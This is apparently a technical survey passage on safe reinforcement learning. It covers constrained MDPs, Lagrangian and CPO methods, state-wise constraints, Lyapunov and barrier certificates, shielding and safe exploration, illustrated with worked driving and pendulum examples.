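Operations researchers handled a second objective in another way, by putting a limit on it. According to *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2013), they began to solve MDPs by linear programming in 1960, and a chapter in Cyrus Derman's 1970 textbook started the study of MDPs with additional constraints. In a typical problem, a firm minimises the total cost of its stock while keeping shortages below a given level. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* covers a controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and optimises one under limits on the others.

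The model at the centre of safe RL is about as old as Bertsekas and Rhodes's 1971 method for keeping a system inside a target tube. But the model was designed for quantities such as delays and shortages, where the operator often cares about the average.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost and a budget to an MDP. The task is to find a policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

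subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

The symbols have the following meanings:

- r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps.
- c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs at the same steps.
- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which gives less weight to later steps.
- d is the budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

If the cost is 1 when the system enters a failure state, the run ends there, and γ is 1, then J_C is the probability of failure. With a smaller γ, J_C underestimates that probability. For example, if γ is 0.99, a policy that always crashes at step 300 has an expected cost of 0.049, so it meets a budget of 0.05.

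Suppose the driver's crash probability may be at most 0.05, and let x be the share of runs driven fast. The average reward is 10x + 6(1 − x) and the crash probability is 0.1x, so x can be at most one half. The best policy tosses a coin to choose between the two speeds and gets an average reward of 8. Larger problems work in the same way, with the unknowns being the shares of time that the policy spends on each action in each state. The reward and the cost are both linear in these shares, so a linear program finds the best policy if the model is known and not too large.

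Without the coin, the driver's best option within the budget is to drive slowly and earn 6. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that does not randomise, but a CMDP may not. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that randomised policies are hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people want to know who is accountable for a decision and why the system made it. Ruling them out also makes the computation harder. Even checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large problem.

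### Why a penalty is not a constraint

A simpler idea is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward for every crash and then use ordinary RL. Fast driving is then worth 10 − 0.1λ on average, and slow driving is still worth 6. The best policy always drives fast if the penalty is below 40 and always drives slowly if it is above 40. At exactly 40, both speeds and every mixture of them are worth 6, so maximizing reward does not favor the coin toss over driving fast every time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general argument that even the ideal penalty does not turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

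A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty for crashing. With a penalty of 50, fast driving is worth 5 and slow driving is worth 6, so the driver goes slowly. If the reward for slow driving drops to 4, the driver switches to going fast, although fast driving is as dangerous as before. Under the constraint, the share of fast runs would stay at one half.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, objected to penalties for similar reasons. In a chemical plant the reward is the yield, and they thought it inappropriate to measure an explosion on the same scale when human lives are at stake. They added that someone who sets a large penalty still doesn't know how likely an explosion is.

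### Letting the penalty adjust itself

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but lets the algorithm set it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, start from the function

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is zero or more. For the driver this is

L = 6 + 4x − λ·(0.1x − 0.05)

For any given λ, the learner looks for the x that makes L largest. When λ is below 40, this is x = 1, which gives L = 10 − 0.05λ. When λ is above 40, it is x = 0, which gives L = 6 + 0.05λ. The method then looks for the λ that minimizes this largest value. The two lines meet at λ = 40, where L is 8, the same as the reward of the best mixture. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the two values agree only under certain conditions. The multiplier also shows how much the best reward would rise with a larger crash budget. Here, raising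 the budget by 0.01 would raise the best reward by 0.4.

A learner doesn't know the crash probabilities in advance, so it searches for λ by trial. After each round of runs it applies the rule

new λ = λ + α·(J_C − d), or zero if that is negative

where α sets the speed. Crashing too often raises the multiplier, and staying under the budget lowers it. With α = 60 and a starting value of zero, a learner that always picks the better action behaves as follows:

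| Round | λ before | Choice | Crash probability | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 0.1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Fast | 0.1 | 6 |
| 14 | 39 | Fast | 0.1 | 42 |
| 15 | 42 | Slow | 0 | 39 |
| 16 | 39 | Fast | 0.1 | 42 |

The learner drives fast for fourteen rounds, at twice the permitted risk, and then alternates between slow and fast driving indefinitely. Over those later rounds its reward averages 8 and its average risk stays within the budget, but its policy in any single round is either too dangerous or too slow. A smaller α delays the first switch to slow driving and reduces the swings in λ, but after that the learner still changes speed every round.

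Neural-network policies usually change gradually, so they oscillate rather than flip. In an idealised version with tiny steps, x and λ circle the solution without ever settling on it. The multiplier adds up past excesses just as the integral term in an industrial controller adds up past errors, and it can respond just as late.

### Learning the risk of an error state

Geibel and Wysotzki brought the constrained formulation to a learning program, three years after others had first built Lyapunov functions into RL. They defined risk as the probability of ending in an error state, their term for a failure state. Their program learns two numbers for each action, its value and its risk, and chooses actions by

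ξ·value − risk

The weight ξ starts at zero, so the program first learns the safest policy it can find. It then raises ξ step by step until the risk exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. Since ξ corresponds to 1/λ, this is like starting with a very large penalty and lowering it. Geibel and Wysotzki allowed only policies that do not randomise, partly because these are more predictable. In the driving example, their method would result in driving slowly.

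Geibel and Wysotzki tested their method on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column and has a randomly varying inflow. The controller should keep the outflow near 0.8, while the level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for all 16 time steps with a chosen probability. When that probability was 90%, the learned controller's squared deviation from the ideal outflow was 0.02, against 0.048 for an earlier method that solved the problem from its equations. But the learned controller could measure the level at every step, while the earlier method fixed all the outflows in advance. When the learner also had to fix its outflows in advance, its deviation was 0.062. The improvement at this setting therefore came from using the level measurements rather than from learning.

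They also ran an earlier algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch that guards against bad rewards. It always set the outflow to 0.8, at every level of risk aversion they tried. That choice earns a perfect reward every time, just as fast driving always earns 10, so there were no bad rewards to guard against.

Starting with the safest policy doesn't make the training safe. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that Geibel's method has to visit error states repeatedly before it can estimate the risk. This is harmless in a simulated tank, but a helicopter learning this way would have to crash many times.

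### From one criterion among several to the standard one

When García and Fernández surveyed safe RL in 2015, constraints were one option among several. They divided the field into methods that change what the learner optimises and methods that change how it explores. The first group uses constrained, worst-case, risk-sensitive and a few other criteria. The second uses outside knowledge or a measure of risk to steer the learner away from danger. Ten years later, Kushwaha and colleagues described the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the prevalent formalism.

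In 2016 Dario Amodei and five co-authors named safe exploration as one of the open problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel had already used the term in the title of a 2012 paper. In that paper, as Wachi and colleagues describe it, the learner must always be able to return to its safe starting state. Abbeel later helped bring constraints into deep RL by writing *Constrained Policy Optimization* with three co-authors.

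### Limiting each update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to respect the budget, not only the final one. Their algorithm, CPO, extends trust region policy optimisation, which improves a neural-network policy in small steps because a single bad update can ruin it. CPO repeats the following steps:

1. It runs the current policy and records the rewards and costs.
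2. From these records it predicts how much reward and cost a slightly different policy would collect.
3. It chooses the new policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the budget and which differ from the current policy by no more than a limit δ.
4. If no such policy exists, it makes a change that only reduces the cost.

The limit δ applies to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. The limit is needed because the prediction assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as often as the current one does, which becomes less accurate the more the policies differ.

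CPO recalculates its multiplier at every update instead of adjusting an old one, so it avoids the delay of the Lagrangian method. The driving example has only one decision, so the predictions are exact if the learner knows the crash probabilities. With δ at 0.01, a policy that starts out driving fast in 5% of runs would reach 50% in about eight updates and stay there, without ever exceeding the budget.

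For longer tasks, Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the expected cost after each update:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the permitted excess over the budget is 1,400 times ε. If the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. Making δ a hundred times smaller makes the permitted excess only ten times smaller.

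Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never exceeds the budget, but its steps would be too small to be practical. CPO approximates that update, and its implementation adds further approximations by using simplified formulas and estimates from samples. Achiam and colleagues promise "near-constraint satisfaction" in their abstract, while Wachi and colleagues list CPO as having no safety guarantee in their table of algorithms.

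In the paper's simulations, CPO mostly worked as intended. The robots ranged from a point mass to a simple humanoid with 102 state variables, far beyond the six or so that a Hamilton-Jacobi grid can handle. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. The Lagrangian method kept it within the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

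Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties on the four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1, the robot far exceeded the limit, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. CPO's inventors ran all these comparisons themselves, though they gave the Lagrangian method the same kind of limited update. Researchers still build on CPO, most recently in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

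### An average over runs, or a limit in every state

The policy that tosses a coin crashes in 5% of runs, yet it counts as safe under the CMDP. The average also doesn't show where the crashes happen. Suppose that 5% of a firm's journeys start on one street. A policy that crashes on every journey from that street and on no others still meets a budget of 0.05. Geibel and Wysotzki's formulation can rule out such a policy because it applies the threshold to each starting state separately.

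The alternative is a state-wise constraint, which limits the cost at every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many real requirements are of this kind. For instance, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. Being correct on average isn't enough, because one mistake can break the glass. For the driver, a state-wise ban on crashes rules out fast driving altogether and leaves a reward of 6.

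Only the state-wise constraint matches control theory's safe set, which is the set of states from which some controller can keep the system out of the failure set forever. They match only if disturbances have a known bound. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, there may be no policy that is certain to avoid a crash, and engineers have to settle for a high probability of avoiding one.

What the cost measures also matters. A cost that records only collisions is still zero for the car that is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, although a crash is already unavoidable. Wachi and colleagues note that a control barrier function h fits the state-wise form if the cost is −h and the limit is zero. With h = p − v²/10, the car's cost is already 10, so the car violates the constraint before it hits anything.

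In theory, an average constraint with a budget of zero is equivalent to a state-wise ban, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations have probability zero. With this budget, the multiplier in the Lagrangian method can never fall, and the driver eventually slows down permanently. But the multiplier rises only when the driver crashes. Gu and colleagues also warn that a budget of zero may lead to very poor rewards.

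Average constraints remain popular largely because they are convenient. The expected cost has the same mathematical form as the expected reward, so an algorithm can combine them into one quantity and reuse the methods of ordinary RL. Gu and colleagues found that most CMDP methods use cumulative costs, and consider such costs natural for tasks like allocating resources.

Some later work adapts CPO's limited updates to the stricter requirement. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy state-wise constraints with high probability. The theoretically correct step is often very small, so the method makes the same compromise as CPO and takes a larger step inside a trust region.

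Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to enforce a state-wise constraint during training as well. One keeps the learner within a set of policies known to be safe, typically using a control barrier function, which requires a lot of prior knowledge about the system. The other starts with a single safe policy and tries new ones only after gathering enough information to confirm they are safe. It needs less prior knowledge but explores more cautiously.

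## How have learning and control theory been combined?

To stay safe while it learns, a program needs some advance knowledge of the system. Control theory often expresses this knowledge as a certificate, a function of the state that proves a system stable or safe, such as a Lyapunov function or a control barrier function. Engineers can supply the certificate and let the program learn only the task. They can also have the program learn a model from which a certificate follows, or learn the certificate itself. The guarantees available during learning generally get weaker as the program has more to learn.

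### Learning within a fixed certificate

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) let an agent switch among a few controllers, each designed by engineers to lower a known Lyapunov function L. The agent learns when to use each controller. If every choice lowers L by at least Δ per step, the system reaches its target within L/Δ steps, rounded up. As with any Lyapunov function, the system also stays within a known region on the way. Both results hold even if the agent picks controllers at random.

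One of their test problems was a simulated pendulum that must come to rest upright as quickly as possible. With θ as the angle from upright and u as the motor's torque, it obeys

d²θ/dt² = sin θ + u

The energy E = (dθ/dt)²/2 + cos θ is −1 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 1 when it stands upright at rest. Since dE/dt = u·dθ/dt, pushing in the direction of motion adds energy, so L = 1 − E can serve as the Lyapunov function. If every available action adds at least 0.05 to E per step, then within 40 steps the pendulum has enough energy to reach the top.

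Perkins and Barto also tested agents without such restrictions. They had to cap the pendulum's speed in the simulation because some of these agents learned to spin it ever faster. Across four control problems, the restricted agents performed reasonably from the start and learned faster.

The guarantee holds during and after training, with almost any learning algorithm. The method suits tasks such as stabilizing a system or following a path. But someone must first find L and the controllers using an accurate model, and the method's restrictions may exclude the best policy.

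A program can construct a Lyapunov function from a policy already known to be safe, so an engineer doesn't have to supply one. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) describes how Yinlam Chow and three co-authors did this in 2018 for constrained Markov decision processes. If the safe policy has an expected total cost of 0.03 and the budget is 0.05, the method spreads the unused 0.02 over future steps as an allowance. The Lyapunov function, L, is the expected future cost of the safe policy including that allowance. A new policy qualifies if, in every state, its immediate cost plus the discounted expected L of the next state is at most L in the current state. Every policy that qualifies stays within the budget. In practice the program has to estimate L, and a policy that appears to qualify may exceed the budget if the estimate is wrong.

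Shielding comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Mohammed Alshiekh and five co-authors applied it to RL in 2018. An engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In an example from *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a submarine in a video game must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Software turns the rule into an automaton that tracks the relevant history, which takes 31 states for this rule. The software then combines the automaton with a simplified model of the environment to find the actions after which the agent might be unable to avoid breaking the rule. The shield replaces those actions with safe ones.

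The simplified model covers only the dynamics that matter for safety and usually makes worst-case assumptions about them. If the model is correct, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) report that agents learned better with a shield than without one, but consider the need for prior information a key drawback.

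### Learning the model

Some of this information can come from data if the program tracks how uncertain its model is. In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp and three co-authors used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. Their algorithm gradually enlarges the region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller provably brings the system back to its target.

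Suppose the model predicts that the controller halves a deviation x at each step, but the prediction could be wrong by up to 0.1·x². The deviation is certain to shrink only if 0.5·|x| + 0.1·x² is less than |x|, so the proven region extends to deviations of 5. If new data halve the margin of error, the region extends to 10. The algorithm collects such data by trying inputs whose effects are still uncertain, but only those certain to keep the system in the proven region.

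In a simulation, the algorithm improved a neural-network controller for an inverted pendulum without ever letting the pendulum fall. Its guarantee holds with high probability during training as well as for the final controller, but it assumes a known limit on how irregular the true dynamics can be. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the method relies on manual resets of the system at every time step. The method also divides the state space into a grid, which is practical only when there are few state variables.

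Learning-based predictive control uses a learned model in model predictive control. In the general approach Brunke and colleagues describe, engineers split the dynamics into a known part and a part the program learns from data. Better data reduce the uncertainty the planner must allow for. In the chemical reaction from earlier sections, disturbances can add up to 1 degree a minute, and the largest safe set consists of deviations within 2 degrees. If data show that disturbances stay within 0.5 degrees a minute, the set grows to deviations within 2.5 degrees. But data can support the smaller bound only with a certain confidence, so the safety guarantee becomes probabilistic.

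Some of these controllers have a backup policy, and a recent one ensures that the system can always return to a safe state. According to Wendl and colleagues, methods with backup policies can keep the system safe during learning but do not guarantee that the learner eventually finds the best policy.

Their own algorithm, SOOPER, provides both guarantees under certain assumptions. It starts with a cautious policy, which can come from a simulator or old data, and learns a model as it goes. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then handing over to the cautious policy. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the run has cost 4 so far. The learner may act if the estimate is 5, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 7. The learner trains in its own model, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take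 over. Its reward at that point is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would collect, so training favours actions that earn more.

Wendl and colleagues trained a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout training and ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy. The theorem limits only the expected total cost of each run, so individual collisions are still possible. It also assumes that the model's margins of error are reliable, and the practical version estimates them from disagreement among several neural networks.

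For systems with a finite number of states, a program can estimate the model by counting how often each action leads from one state to another. If an action has caused no crashes in 100 trials, the simple estimate of its crash probability is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. After 10,000 trials without a crash, the interval extends only to about 0.04%. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate such intervals for all transitions and build a shield that works for the worst probabilities within them. With a stated confidence, the shield keeps the probability of breaking the rule below a chosen limit, both during and after training. The samples have to come from a simulator or earlier operation, because the program has no shield while collecting them. The engineer must also know which transitions are possible,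 or a minimum probability for any that are.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on two versions of each of three small problems, including a Pac-Man game, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level with few samples. The robust shields met that level but earned less until they had more data. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals too wide to build a robust shield. The safety figures come from only 15 episodes per measurement, averaged over three training runs, so they could easily miss rare failures.

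### Learning the certificate

A neural barrier function replaces the engineer's formula for the margin h with a neural network. Training penalises the network wherever it gives an unsafe state a positive value, or where no available input satisfies the barrier condition. The idea fits RL well because barrier and Lyapunov functions can both be learned, as Kushwaha and Biron note. They date most research on these functions in RL to 2017 or later, at least fifteen years after Perkins and Barto.

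A network that is almost right can still be unsafe. Suppose it learns h = p − v²/10.5 for the car approaching a wall, when the correct function is p − v²/10. At 20 m/s, the learned function gives 38 m as a safe stopping distance, but the car needs 40 m. If the car starts braking 38 m from the wall, it hits the wall at more than 4 m/s. Low error on the training examples therefore does not guarantee safety during training or afterwards. A guarantee requires a separate proof that the condition holds at every state in the set, including those between the examples.

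In Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, one policy pursues reward while a learned backup policy minimises the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. The program also learns to estimate, for each proposed action, the risk of taking it once and then following the backup policy. If this risk exceeds the limit for that step, the backup policy acts instead. The limits for all steps must add up to no more than the total permitted risk.

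With a known model, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If the program estimates the model by counting, the guarantee holds only after it has visited every combination of state and action enough times. The number of visits needed for each combination grows with (H/ε)² times the number of states, where H is how many steps ahead the program checks and ε is roughly the allowance per step. For 100 states, 10 steps and an allowance of 0.01, that is about 10⁸ visits to each combination, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. A third version learns the risk without a model, and its guarantee holds only once its estimates have converged.

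In tests with a known model, RECREG got more reward than an earlier probabilistic shield on all four tasks. On a media-streaming task that required 96% safety, it achieved 95.1%, a shortfall within the measurement error.

RECREG's backup policy learns from a cost that is 1 when the agent breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. For a car learning to brake, such a cost is 0 whether the car stops 20 m or 1 m from the wall, so the learner has no evidence that braking later is dangerous until it first crashes. If the signal is instead the distance to the wall, runs that end 20, 10 and 3 m away already show the trend. The learner can still extrapolate wrongly, but it gets useful information from every run. However, someone has to define the distance, which is harder for a rule about divers than for a wall.

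Adding up the distances, as RL adds up rewards, would let many steps far from the wall outweigh a crash. The safety recursion of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids this by keeping only the smallest margin. But without a discount factor, repeated updates need not converge to a single answer. Jaime Fisac and co-authors added one in 2019. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build on their version, which without random transitions is

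V(x) = (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(next x) }

Here g is the safety margin, u the control input, d the disturbance and γ the discount factor. The first term gives the present margin extra weight, which makes the value too optimistic when danger lies ahead. The car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s has a true safety value of −10. With one-second steps and γ at 0.9, the formula gives about −3, which still marks the car as unsafe. With γ at 0.8, it gives about +3 and wrongly marks the car as safe. The discount factor therefore has to be close to 1.

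Rao and colleagues learn the task and the safety value together. Their formula essentially takes the smaller of two numbers: the reward an action should bring and the safety value of the current policy. A dangerous action therefore gets a low value however large its expected reward, which a fixed penalty cannot ensure. The safety margin must be scaled large enough that it does not also limit the value of safe actions.

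For a finite number of states, and under certain assumptions, the method provably converges to a policy that is always safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. The proof does not guarantee safety during training, and it does not strictly cover neural networks. A neural-network version was tested in eleven simulated environments where an adversary disturbed the robots. Its average cost over 1,500 test runs per environment never exceeded 0.03. On a one-legged hopping robot, it earned 3,267 points, compared with 1,374 for the best alternative. On a two-legged walker, a Lagrangian method earned more, 3,963 against 2,870, but its average cost was 0.25.

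### When a filter hides the learner's mistakes

Filters and shields can slow learning by changing the learner's actions without feeding the change back to it. Suppose a car is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and its barrier filter requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more. Whether the learner proposes accelerating at 5 m/s², coasting, or braking at 2 m/s², the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s², so all three proposals earn the same reward. The reward doesn't show that braking at 2 m/s² was nearly right, and the learner may come to depend on the filter.

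*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem action aliasing. It compares two ways of training with a filter that chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learner has to discover its effects from experience. The second treats the filter as part of the policy, and the algorithm calculates how a slight change in the proposed action would change the executed action. In the car example, the executed action would not change at all, so this state contributes nothing to the policy's update. With several inputs, the algorithm loses only the information about moving the action straight towards or away from the safe boundary.

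Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, both arrangements have the same best achievable result. In their experiments, action aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies that arrangement could match or beat the other.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the filter's correction. The three proposals above need corrections of 7.5, 2.5 and 0.5 m/s², so the penalty shrinks as the learner's proposals get closer to an allowed action. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained with proportional penalties often did better than those trained with a constant penalty or none. Experiments on real quadrotors confirmed this in 2025. RECREG instead assigns a value of zero to every action that its shield rejects. Because it assumes that rewards are never negative, no allowed action can have a lower value.

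Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace abrupt switching with a gradual blend:

executed action = (1 − λ)·(learner's action) + λ·(safe action)

The weight λ rises from 0 well inside the safe set to 1 at its boundary, and the program learns how sharply it should rise. Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.38 at a sharpness setting of 1 but only 0.08 at a setting of 5. The blend also reduces the learner's random exploration as the system approaches the boundary. As long as λ is below 1, changing the learner's proposal still changes the executed action, so training can still distinguish better proposals from worse ones.

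Cao and colleagues, who include Lui Sha of the Simplex architecture, compared the blend with Simplex-style switching on a cart that balances a pole. The safe controller pulled the cart to the centre, but the task required the cart to stand 10 or 20 cm away. With switching, the safe controller's interventions stopped becoming rarer after about 20,000 steps, and the learner's value estimates became unstable. With blending, the learner relied less and less on the safe controller.

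The blended controller had no violations in any of four simulated tasks. On a quadrotor, its return was 741, compared with 17.5 for switching, which also had 50 violations. On a four-legged robot, a barrier filter had about 17,500 violations. A valid barrier function with an accurate model would have prevented them, so this is not a fair test of barrier filters in general. The blended controller also learned on a real cart and pole at 50 commands a second. Its safety guarantee applies during and after training, but it comes from the safe controller, which engineers must first design and certify with a model of the system.

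## What can be guaranteed when the system is not known in advance?

A learner with no model of its system, and no substitute for one, cannot be safe from the start. Suppose a program can press one of two buttons and knows only that one brings unlimited gains and the other unlimited losses. Liaw and Plaut discuss this as the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025). The program can find out which is which only by pressing one, so any algorithm would have to guess.

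Control theory has the same difficulty. Hsu and colleagues mention an extreme "agnostic" model in which any state can follow any other. This model is never wrong, but failure could follow any state, so its largest safe set is empty.

Even a rough bound on an unknown system can make safe learning possible. Suppose each step multiplies the state x by an unknown constant a, and a trial lasts one step and must end with x between −4 and 4. If a is known to lie between 1 and 3, the program can start at x = 1. The next x equals a, so the trial is safe and the program learns a exactly. If a has no known bound, only x = 0 is certain to be a safe start, but x then stays at 0 whatever a is, so the program learns nothing. For linear systems with n state variables, *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) presents an algorithm that either learns the dynamics in at most n safe one-step trials or proves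 that safe learning is impossible.

Without such knowledge, a learner can at best make failures rarer. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, greatly reduced failures during learning without a model, but could guarantee safety only afterwards. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed". The usual forms of prior knowledge are:

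- A safe starting controller, or a fallback action such as standing still.
- A bound on the model's error, for example that the brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s².
- Smoothness, which limits how quickly danger can change between similar states. If a robot measures a safety margin of 3 at one spot, and the margin changes by at most 1 per metre, every spot within 3 m is safe.
- A simulator. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) assumes a perfect one, which returns a sample of the next state for any state and action.
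- Resets, which put the system back in its starting state after each run.
- A mentor, whom the program can ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

### A car with uncertain brakes

A car is approaching a wall at 20 m/s. Its maximum deceleration is fixed but unknown, somewhere between 4 and 6 m/s². To be certain of stopping in time, it must start braking 20²/8 = 50 m from the wall, the distance it needs if the deceleration is only 4 m/s². Once measurements from repeated stops have narrowed the range to between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², it needs only 20²/9.6, or about 41.7 m. The best estimate is 5 m/s² both before and after, but the smaller uncertainty lets the car brake more than 8 m later.

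With no allowance for error, the estimate of 5 m/s² gives a stopping distance of 40 m, so a car that brakes 45 m from the wall seems to have 5 m to spare. If the true figure is 4 m/s², the car hits the wall at 6.3 m/s, even with the brakes fully on.

If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating the braking to within 0.2 with 95% confidence takes about 24 stops, and estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 96. Halving the error always takes four times the data, which is why so many of the bounds below contain 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. The interval can still be wrong one time in twenty, and it is valid only if the brakes and the road stay the same.

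The first test must also be safe. If a car starts 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and we know only that its braking is between 4 and 6 m/s², it may be able to stop, but nobody can guarantee it.

### Being able to go back

Theories of exploration in RL commonly assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't fly back after a crash. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore require that a learner recalled at a random moment be able to return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level.

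Safe exploration requires knowing a way back, not just knowing that one exists. Suppose a valley has two exits, one open and the other a fatal trap. A rover that doesn't know which is which should stay out of the valley.

Averaging over the possibilities can also mislead. Suppose a slope is equally likely to be climbable or too steep. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying will eventually get up. But if the real slope is too steep, every attempt fails.

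Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets their requirement is NP-hard in general. They replaced the requirement with a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently but that rules out some safe policies.

They tested the method in a simulation based on height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. They measured how much it reduced the uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps:

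| Safety level | Information gained |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 level to the averaged model did just as badly. But a level of 0.70 allows a 30% chance of not getting back, and the rover began with a map made from orbit. Requiring a way back also rules out only irreversible harm, so a car that scrapes a wall and then drives home meets the requirement. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) combines this requirement with smoothness, letting the learner enter a new state only if nearby measurements show it is safe and a path through safe states leads back.

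Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, did not assume reversibility. They studied agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never rule out that something it has neglected is now the best option, so it must keep trying everything. If no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever, every possible event eventually either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent is certain to be either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself.

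More research cannot overturn this proof, but designers can settle for a weaker guarantee. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

Extreme caution also fails if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose for 1,000 rounds, acting either earns 1 every time or loses 999 every time, while doing nothing earns 0. A program that never acts may miss 1,000, and a program that acts even once may lose 999. Liaw and Plaut use this kind of example to prove that no algorithm can guarantee a good result in such conditions.

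### The right penalty can still give an unsafe policy

Much of the theory of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) is about the easier question of whether an algorithm finds a good policy in the end. For the Lagrangian method, the duality gap is the difference between the best reward under the constraint and the lowest value the method can reach by adjusting its multiplier. For the driver who chooses between fast and slow runs, both values are 8, so the gap is zero.

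Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin. The result holds even though the problem is not convex in the policy, because the reward and the cost are both linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. For any two policies, a third policy produces the average of their frequencies. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, so the duality gap is zero.

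For a neural network that can imitate any policy to within ε, the gap is at most

(1 + λ)·B·ε/(1 − γ)

where λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter budget, B is the largest reward or cost per step, and γ is the discount factor. With λ = 5, B = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is 0.6, when the total reward can be as high as 100. However, Paternain and colleagues note that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. Such a network cannot represent a driver who goes fast in half the runs and slowly in the rest.

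Even with no gap, the correct multiplier doesn't single out a safe policy, just as a penalty of 40 left the driver free to go fast every time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrol robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible at its base between them.

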